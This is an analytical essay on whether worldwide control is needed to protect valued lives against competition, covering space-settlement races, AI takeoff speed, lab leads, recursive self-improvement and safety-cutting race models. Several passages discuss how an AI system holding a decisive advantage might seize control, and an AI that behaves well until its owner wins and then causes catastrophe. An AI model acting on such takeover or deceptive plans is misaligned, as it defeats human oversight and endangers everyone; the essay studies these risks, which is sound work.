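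The objection is more convincing for probes than for governments. A bloc that planned to compete for 80 years and then use what it had won to support worthwhile lives would have to keep to that plan through about 20 elections, if it voted every four years. It also could not postpone everything it values. If staying competitive meant replacing conscious workers with unconscious software, those workers would not be there to enjoy the outcome. The bloc could only plan to create others like them later, and someone would still have to want to do so. Patience can therefore protect a claim on future resources with little sacrifice, but it does much less for the people alive during the competition.

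The argument from patience also requires that it eventually become safe to stop competing. Assadi therefore connects it to defence, because a group can turn to its own values once its rivals can no longer take what it has. If that time never comes, the second bloc waits for ever and lives just as its rival does.

### When a smaller share is safe

Farming shows that selection among communities can override what their members want. Assadi describes how farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Almost nobody chose this outcome for humanity, and no community could have prevented it by continuing to hunt and gather on good land.

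In this example, the larger groups' growth did harm because it let them take land from the smaller ones. On some remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, hunter-gatherers may have kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

Modern states seem to be under less pressure. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this hurts them, because nuclear power is generally safer, yet rivals have not eliminated them for it. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, incomes could return to subsistence level, as Bostrom also fears, which would leave no room for choices that bring no competitive advantage. Second, technology currently changes so fast that no single set of institutions has time to displace all others before conditions change again. If technology stopped improving, one set would have time to do so.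 An end to growth would therefore stabilise the shares of the two blocs only if each could hold on to what it had.

How long a bloc with a shrinking share can defend itself depends on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose the second bloc is safe as long as its rival is no more than three times its size. If the rival grows at 20 per cent a year and the second bloc at 16 per cent, the second bloc is safe for about 32 years. If it could hold off a rival 20 times its size, it would be safe for about 88 years. That would be long enough if growth stopped after a millionfold expansion, when the rival would be about 15 times as large.

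Assadi's example of North Korea suggests that a ratio of 20 is not absurd. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. But if only one nuclear power developed the technology to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the others without having outgrown them at all.

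Bostrom distrusts an unregulated market because of theft, drifting values and free riding. Theft and changes of values can go in both directions, but he expects theft to move resources towards the non-eudaemonic side on balance, because that side is more productive. The eudaemonic population holds steady only if it wins over at least as many agents or descendants as it loses.

These are good reasons to want a government, but most don't support a world government in particular. A state can police theft among its citizens and use taxes to make everyone contribute to the survival of eudaemonic life. It can also try to slow changes in values. Bostrom suggests safety pacts, in which an agent gives a trusted party the power to reverse any change to its mind that the agent would not have approved beforehand. Agents could make such pacts without a singleton, and a singleton would need something similar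 because its citizens' values could also drift.

Free riding could reappear between states if each would be content for eudaemonic life to survive elsewhere while another state pays for it. The problem is milder with a few large powers than with a million individuals. For example, if a bloc would pay up to 10 units for eudaemonic life to survive and the cost is 6, it gains by paying the full cost even if no other bloc contributes.

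Two of Bostrom's worries are beyond a single state's control. One is that another power could rob the state if its defences failed. The other is what will happen to resources that nobody owns yet.

### Resources that nobody owns

Even perfect respect for property would protect only what the second bloc already owned. Bostrom allows that eudaemonic agents might claim some new territory, but expects more efficient rivals to reach most of it first. He takes the dynamics of this race from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models what happens when colonists spread from star to star and nobody can enforce property rights ahead of them.

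In the model, small ships called seeds land at oases, such as stars, build colonies there and send out more seeds. The first to arrive owns the oasis. At the very front of the wave, where every oasis is still free, the number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

G = N/A

Here N is the number of seeds a colony launches and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony launches 1,000 seeds and 1 in 100 survives. Then A is 100 and G is 10, and the colonists have resources to spare. A lineage that left each oasis sooner, or built fewer but faster ships, might let G fall to 5. It would still multiply, and it would pull ahead of the others and become the new front. A still faster lineage can then overtake it in the same way, and the process ends only when G has fallen to 1. At a stable front, therefore, each oasis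 produces on average one surviving colony, and the colonists have put all their other resources into getting there first, because those who would have used some for music or friendship have fallen behind.

Hanson does not claim that this must happen. His model requires colonists whose values differ or can change, colonies free to act on those values, and enough time for the fastest to take over the front. Pressure also eases behind the front, where later generations stay longer at each oasis, and some oases may never be colonised. But Hanson suggests that companies may behave in a similar way as they spread through a space of possible designs, so the problem could arise on Earth, without space colonisation.

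Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) challenges the idea that such a race must burn up most of the resources it reaches. Hanson assumes that colonists travel in short hops, which gives selection many generations to act, but there are few generations if probes can fly directly to distant galaxies. Sandberg also calculates that even very fast settlement would use only a small part of the resources within reach, and concludes that large-scale settlement need not be wasteful.

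His result for direct rivals is worse for the smaller group. Suppose two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans. The group with more resources can send a probe of the same mass to every destination the other has chosen, use more energy to launch it, and arrive first everywhere. The larger group then gets all the unclaimed resources, rather than a share in proportion to its size. If the second bloc entered such a race after 65 years, with 10 per cent of the world economy, it might get nothing.

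Several things could soften this outcome. Collisions with interstellar dust limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and once both groups reach that limit, extra energy gives no advantage. A group can also win by surprise or by using its resources better. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources immediately sends probes to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive in 240 years. A second group's slower probes would take 361 years, but if the group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years, provided the first group doesn't do the same.

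Sandberg assumes that claimed territory is secure, because an owner able to convert matter into energy could destroy its resources before an invader captured them. If so, a power that devotes resources to its values can keep what it has, but it risks losing its share of whatever is still unclaimed, which in space is nearly everything.

Rules for dividing space would have to come early, because coordination becomes impossible over great distances. Sandberg warns of major waste if settlers lose contact before they have agreed on good ground rules. A singleton would have the same difficulty with its own colonies. Bostrom answers that it could give all colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on, and could delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. Rival powers might use the same technology to bind each other, by building agreed rules into every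 probe and inspecting one another's probes before launch. The case of unowned resources therefore shows a need for binding rules among everyone able to launch, but not for a single agency that also governs everything else.

### Choice or competition

Assadi asks more generally when competition rather than choice will determine the future. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition leads the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This could happen through a lasting equilibrium that no one can leave, or because competition changes what people want, so that a later generation freely chooses something its ancestors would have rejected. The definition doesn't imply that such a future would be bad.

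Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent it. A world government could forbid practices that win but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among several powers could achieve the same by agreement. Or a strong advantage for defence could let each community ignore its competitors. If at least one of the three is necessary, the probability of an evolutionary future can be no lower than the product of three probabilities:

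P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.21. Assadi proposes no estimate and argues only that one would need to be very confident about the future to dismiss the possibility. But the confidence required at each step is not extreme, since three probabilities of 0.2 give a product of less than 1 per cent. The main weakness of such a low estimate is that the three failures are likely to occur together. A world that has failed to unite has probably also had trouble reaching agreements, so the second probability should be fairly high if the first condition has failed.

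Bostrom's claim seems to leave out two of Assadi's three conditions, but part of the difference is in the terms, since Bostrom counts stable alliances and self-enforcing moral codes as singletons. If every effective form of coordination counts, the claim that only a singleton would work is nearly true by definition, and defence and patience are the only real exceptions. Assadi acknowledges that the boundary is unclear and wonders whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Still, an agreement among rivals on one subject, such as limiting ozone-destroying chemicals, falls short of a singleton because it leaves each of them independent in everything else. If such an agreement could keep eudaemonic policies from becoming a handicap, Bostrom's claim would be false as it stands.

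Even a world government might not last long enough to end evolutionary competition for good. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up into rival states would have ruled for a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. According to Hanson (2008), the behaviour of our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, which is a matter of degree.

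### When the conclusion follows

Bostrom's conclusion that only a singleton would work follows if four things are true together:

- Protecting valued traits has a lasting cost in growth, which a power can neither postpone nor make up by copying its rivals.
- At least one rival refuses to bear the cost, and the others cannot change its mind by agreement or pressure.
- Growth continues for long enough that the difference becomes large.
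- A larger power can take what a smaller one holds, or most of what matters is still unclaimed and goes to the largest.

If any one of these is false, a power can protect what it values without governing the world. A small, well-defended country might do so indefinitely, and a patient one might do so if the race eventually ends. Two rivals that both accept slower growth can do so for as long as neither defects. A defector that began with 1 per cent of the world economy and grew at 20 per cent a year, while everyone else grew at 16 per cent, would take about 136 years to match everyone else's combined output, and the others could respond long before that.

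Whether worldwide control is needed also depends on the goal. Eudaemonic life can survive somewhere as long as one place can defend itself. The case for binding rules for everyone is much stronger if the goal is for most of the reachable universe to go to worthwhile lives, because whichever power cared least about such lives could win all the unclaimed resources in Sandberg's race.

The argument from growth is weak for policy in the next decade or so. After ten years of growing at 16 per cent a year against 20, the second bloc would still have about 42 per cent of the total, and even at 80 per cent against 100 it would have 26 per cent. A large state could therefore protect valued traits at home and see whether others followed, without waiting for a singleton.

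A country might ban AI systems that copy themselves across borders and still be unable to keep them out, if they could run on computers elsewhere. Even a country with no economic rivals to fear would then need other countries to act, and weak enforcement in any one of them could undo its efforts. That is a reason for every country with enough computing power to host such systems to adopt common rules on self-copying, even if protecting valued traits did not slow economic growth at all.

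## Forming a singleton through one project's lead

A common rule on self-copying binds everyone only if someone can enforce it. Several powers could agree to enforce it together, or one project could enforce it alone if its lead were large enough to dominate the world. Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines the term more strictly, requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. A company with the world's best AI system would not meet this definition if a rival government could still bomb its data centres.

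### The speed of takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that how far ahead the leading project gets depends heavily on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far more intelligent than all of humanity combined, a transition he calls the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will almost certainly complete it before any other project begins its own. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or years could lead to either outcome.

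He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the project's staff and outside researchers whose work they can use. Later the system may contribute more than all of them combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. From then on, each improvement also increases the effort that goes into the next one.

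In one of his illustrations, a system doubles in capability every 18 months before the crossover and becomes easier to improve as it grows. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Under the same equation, if a rival takes the same path two months behind, the leader is only about 17 per cent more capable when the rival reaches its own crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, it is about 80 times as capable as the rival, though the lag is still two months.

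A project could gain a decisive advantage even while others were partway through their own takeoff. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover.

Leads of that length are common. Bostrom compares six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, and the second country followed the first after about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Spies and published research often helped the follower. Bostrom suggests that an AI project might leak less if software did most of the work, since there would be no disgruntled employees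 for competitors to hire or bribe.

The weak point in this account is R. Bostrom had no measurements of it and says the shape of the curve is not yet well understood. Some of the work may also not speed up. As Takahashi notes, a system trying to improve its hardware has to test new physical effects by experiment, and simulating them in enough detail is generally slower than running the experiment. Katja Grace (2014), in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 7*, adds that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

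### Local or shared growth

Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued over this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from obscurity to overwhelming superiority once its system could improve itself. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each neutron leads, on average, to fewer than one in the next generation, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes.

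Hanson replied that the gains from faster growth have nearly always spread. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but no village or firm used them to overtake everyone else combined, because people traded with the innovators and copied them. A project that kept its discoveries secret would have to make all the others on its own, while its competitors shared theirs. He also expected an AI system's ability to come mainly from a large amount of knowledge and many modest tools, more than any one team could build. Yudkowsky expected it to come from a few deep insights, which one team could find first.

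So far the industry fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. Leading systems need huge amounts of data and chips that their makers buy from others, and several companies have built systems of similar ability. Yudkowsky was right that the core methods could be compact. But his main claim is about what happens after AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so evidence from a market in which people still direct that work can't refute it.

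The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a position between them in the discussion under Grace's post. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. A project that spent a billion dollars a year and became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He made an exception for a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research went almost overnight from a small part of the economy to the largest, a company that had held a ten-thousandth of the world's resources might then hold most of them.

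### The arithmetic of leads

If capability doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is

2^(L/d)

times as capable. The table applies the formula to invented doubling times.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
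| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A project's lead can shrink in months while its advantage in capability grows, if progress speeds up. A six-month lead makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable as its nearest rival when capability doubles every four months, but a two-month lead makes it four times as capable when capability doubles every month. If the doubling time stays constant, a lead of a fixed number of months keeps the leader's relative advantage constant too.

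The ratio overstates the leader's power over others. Takahashi points out that the work needed to solve many problems grows exponentially with their size, so extra computing often brings only a logarithmic benefit. Suppose predicting an opponent one move further ahead takes twice as much computing. A leader with 64 times its rival's computing can then see six moves further than the rival, and one with 1.4 times as much can see about half a move further. Resisting is also easier than conquering. Wu (2022) argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that a rival who learns of a breakthrough needs only enough of it to block the leader, and will usually get that far before the leader can subdue everyone.

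Small advantages can still become permanent by luck. In what Takahashi calls a frozen accident, a project happens to gain a temporary lead and uses it to secure a decisive one before the others can catch up.

### How long leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top position has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

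At a four-month doubling time, seven weeks amounts to a factor of 1.3, which is far from decisive. But these figures are for models, and a company that replaces its own best model keeps the lead. The index also omits unreleased models, so if a laboratory used a much better system internally for six months before releasing it, the system would appear in the data only on the day of release. That kind of lead would matter most in Bostrom's scenario.

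Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea of how far everyone else is behind the leader. In an Epoch AI analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months, but a one-month change is too small to show a trend. If the gap kept growing, neither the leader nor the public could count as much on the public having something nearly as good.

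### Whether AI research feeds itself

Short leads could still become decisive if AI systems began to speed up their own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, give a condition for this that works much like the one for a reactor. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

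- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability) divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The second quantity is the response of research effort to capability, or how much more research gets done when the AI systems that help with it improve.
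- The third is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which the economists put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch index.

For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. In their model, feedback of this strength makes steady progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, since 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, but progress would slow if people stopped adding researchers and chips. They also find signs that the feedback is getting stronger.

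The gap between the 9 per cent estimate and the 15 per cent threshold is too uncertain to rely on. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the first stage of building a model. The economists' highest estimate for the whole of development is tenfold. With everything else unchanged, this would raise the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But the 15 per cent threshold could also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the economists assume, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold is higher. Laboratories could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems for research.

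Even a product above 1 might produce only a brief acceleration. For example, training a model might consist of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI systems might learn to improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI systems become far better at optimising AI but not at most other work. A company with such systems could have the world's best research software without gaining any influence over armies or factories.

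The condition also applies to capability in general, not to any one company's lead. If five laboratories crossed the threshold in the same month and kept learning from one another, all five would accelerate. The result Yudkowsky expected would require one laboratory to cross the threshold well before the others and keep its discoveries to itself.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might reach dominance more slowly, through trade and investment, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from an AI research group, explores this route. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. But if machines can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, and its growth rate may rise with its size. Forethought models this with

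Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y is a country's output, Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that sets how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world with 40, and that the two neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the first has grown 16-fold, the second has grown less than threefold, and the first has 90 per cent of the total. When the first has grown about 200-fold, it has 99 per cent. Unlike the two blocs in the argument for worldwide control, these do not differ in what they choose to protect. The larger one wins because it is larger.

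Size here means the size of a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Forethought thinks this is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Since a quarter share cannot itself rise eightfold, the calculation has to use the ratio of American to other output. Multiplying that ratio by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives the United States 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

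No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms in several countries. Forethought replies that the leader could cut its ties gradually, or accept a brief fall in output if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster. It finds more convincing the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and a German factory that followed an American system's instructions would build new machines in Germany, where others could study them. To prevent this, the American government would have to spend years blocking sales that made American companies and their customers richer.

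Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race and reviews his efforts to keep it in the lead. Wanting to stay ahead is a weaker aim than planning to leave everyone else behind, though the same export controls could serve either purpose.

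A single company would find it harder. Forethought supposes that a firm with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires a trillion dollars' worth of factories and machines, against about 400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest in nine months, the firm would have to double its stock every month, since nine doublings would multiply it by 512. Forethought estimates that such capital would double about once a year after AI reaches human level, and at that rate the firm would need almost nine years. In a later note, Forethought says the faster growth is more plausible than it first seemed, because the relevant systems would be those that exist after AI has finished a burst of improving itself.

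An economic lead could disappear once technology stopped advancing and others caught up. It might last if the leader had by then claimed most of the solar system's energy and materials. But even a leader with 99 per cent of world output could not stop selection among AI systems in the remaining 1 per cent if whoever controlled it could defend it and run their own AI systems.

### Whether the leader would take over

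The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. During those four years the Americans did not try to rule the world, although some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike to keep the monopoly. In 1946 the American government offered to hand its monopoly to an international agency, but Stalin refused.

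The episode is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the monopoly may not have been decisive. One participant in Grace's reading group argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either claim, but if the second is right, the Americans declined a war they might not have won, and their choice is little evidence of what a government would do if it could win without a fight.

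Bostrom argues that conquest by nuclear war would have been unthinkably destructive even when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, but that a country would be far more tempted to take control if it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. He adds that it is not clear there would be a good moral objection if the country used this power to set up a fair and representative world government.

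He gives several reasons why a human organisation might hold back even so, and why each might fail to restrain an AI system that held the advantage itself:

- States usually value each extra unit of territory or wealth less than the last. They would not risk everything for a 10 per cent chance of becoming ten times as large. An agent that valued every unit equally would be indifferent to that gamble, and would accept it at 11 per cent.
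- People often follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the gain, or settle for what is good enough. An AI system need not.
- Revolutions rarely turn out as their leaders planned, and this discourages anyone who thinks of starting one. A superintelligent system might see the consequences more clearly.
- Conspirators have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. An AI system that was a single unified agent would not have this problem.

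An AI system could lack these things, but Bostrom does not show that it would. Developers might train a system to be cautious or to respect rules, although the race may affect which traits the winning system has. The last reason depends on the system being a single agent. A system that runs as millions of copies with separate tasks and memories might have to worry about factions much as people do.

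The leading company or laboratory may not be the one that decides whether to form a singleton. Bostrom expects governments to try to take over any project on their territory that they believe is close to takeoff, and a powerful state might steal or destroy one abroad. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to start seizing other people's. A state that took over a company's project would gain its lead, but would have a state's inhibitions about using it.

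Fear could override those inhibitions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the leader would have a strong incentive to use superintelligence as soon as it had it, and the runner-up would have a strong incentive to act before then. If China expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months ahead of it, it might consider missile strikes on American data centres. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, claims that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. That coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in weeks, but Iraq's government stayed in power for another 12 years. The winner of such a war would also have to govern the losers to form a singleton.

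### Signs that the route is opening or closing

The most useful number to track is L/d, the lead divided by the doubling time, measured between companies and between countries. A seven-week lead and a four-month doubling time give 0.4. A rise to 2 or 3 would be a clear change, whether it came from longer leads or faster doubling. Outsiders can estimate L/d only for released models. To cover unreleased models, they would also need to know how much better each laboratory's internal systems are and how long it uses them before release.

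A feedback product that passes 1 in one laboratory while staying below 1 in the others would be evidence for this route. If the product rises in all laboratories together, AI may transform the world without giving anyone control of it. A spurt that ends after a few months, with rivals soon at the same level, would count against this route. So would open models that stay only a few months behind while doubling times shorten.

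On the economic route, Forethought thinks the leading country would have to give up a lot of revenue, for example by forbidding its companies to sell their best systems even to friendly countries. A single company's dominance would become more plausible if factories and robots could copy themselves in months. The route would become less feasible if these machines instead appeared in many countries at once, built with rented AI.

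The size of the lead may give little warning. In Bostrom's illustration, with the rival two months behind, the leader does not become twice as capable as the rival until about 16 months after the crossover, but two months later it is 80 times as capable. The doubling time changes sooner, falling from 18 months to 7.5, 4.7 and then 2.7 before the lead reaches a factor of two.

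## What the race selects for before anyone wins it

A project that won control of the world would still have the staff, habits and AI systems that helped it win. Bostrom's remedy needs a singleton that will give up some productivity to protect what people value. A project in a close race has reason to give up some of what people value for speed, because any resources it puts into other aims help its rivals.

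The race could produce a careless winner in three ways. Careless projects may win more often, because precautions take time. Careful projects may drop their precautions when they expect to lose. A project may also keep whichever AI systems speed up its work, even if they are harder to control. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, and some may be easier for the winner to reverse.

### When careless projects win more often

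Suppose a project's speed equals its ability minus its care. Ability and care vary independently between projects, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No project changes its behaviour during the race, and the fastest one wins.

Speed then has a variance of 2. If mₙ is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's expected speed is √2 × mₙ. On average, half of this comes from high ability and half from low care, so the winner's expected care is

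−mₙ/√2

With 2 projects, mₙ is 0.56 and the winner's care is on average 0.40 standard deviations below the mean. This gap grows to 0.82 with 5 projects and 1.09 with 10. A project 0.82 standard deviations below the mean is less careful than about four in five projects.

The result changes if care also helps a project to win, for instance by attracting good staff. Suppose each unit of care directly reduces speed by one unit but also adds h units through such benefits. Speed is then ability minus (1 − h) times care, and the winner's expected care is −(1 − h)mₙ/√(1 + (1 − h)²).

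| Speed regained per unit of care (h) | 2 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.82 | −1.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.52 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.52 | +0.69 |

Adding projects strengthens whichever effect prevails, so on this account merging projects makes the winner more careful only if care slows projects down on balance. Selection on care is also weaker when ability decides the race. If ability varied three times as much as care, the winner among five projects would be only 0.37 below average in care when h is 0.

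Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that care helps a good deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company, and it doesn't give a value for h. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race for superintelligence as well as for better practices.

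Competition can also put careful companies at a disadvantage, at least for a time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. After two fatal crashes, US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, so hiding the limitations eventually set Boeing back too.

The Boeing case suggests that care helps a project win when carelessness would cause failures before the race is over. A company whose AI deletes its customers' files loses customers. But if an AI behaves well until its owner has won and then causes a catastrophe, its faults don't reduce the owner's chances of winning. Competition could therefore produce a winner that is very good at preventing everyday failures but poor at preventing the ones that matter most in a singleton.

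### When careful projects cut corners

The race could make every project careless, even if all of them started out equally careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

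Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much ability matters compared with taking risks. At µ = 2, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as an increase in ability equal to half the full range.

Armstrong and his co-authors find a Nash equilibrium for each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

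If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, all choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

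If each team knows only its own ability, weaker teams take more risks. If every ability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must accept a safety level below s − Δ. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value to the runner-up of letting the leader win. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

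The formulas below use k for en − e + 1. Where the safety formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Its own ability, x | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's ability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

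With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of many. When the importance of ability (µ) is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

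Knowledge of ability is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when taking a risk might be worthwhile. Teams are always safest when they know no one's ability, including their own, but publishing everyone's ability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when abilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own.

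In all three cases the most capable team wins. When teams know only their own capability, the most capable team is also the most careful. The model therefore does not select for careless projects, and all the danger in it comes from teams lowering their standards in response to one another. This would add to the effect in the first illustration.

In the model, safety only slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety to be effective at all. The model also covers what teams know about ability, not what they know about precautions, so its results are a reason to worry about public rankings of AI systems but not an argument against inspectors who check whether rivals are keeping their promises. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and more trust between teams, and note that secrecy can make trust harder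 to build.

### When careless habits spread

Projects may also copy the habits of whoever is doing well. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues study this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies become more common. In their baseline model, *To regulate or not* (2019), projects need a number of development rounds to reach supremacy in some field. In each round, safe projects spend resources on precautions that unsafe projects skip, and unsafe projects advance faster. The first project to finish wins a large prize, and projects that tie share it.

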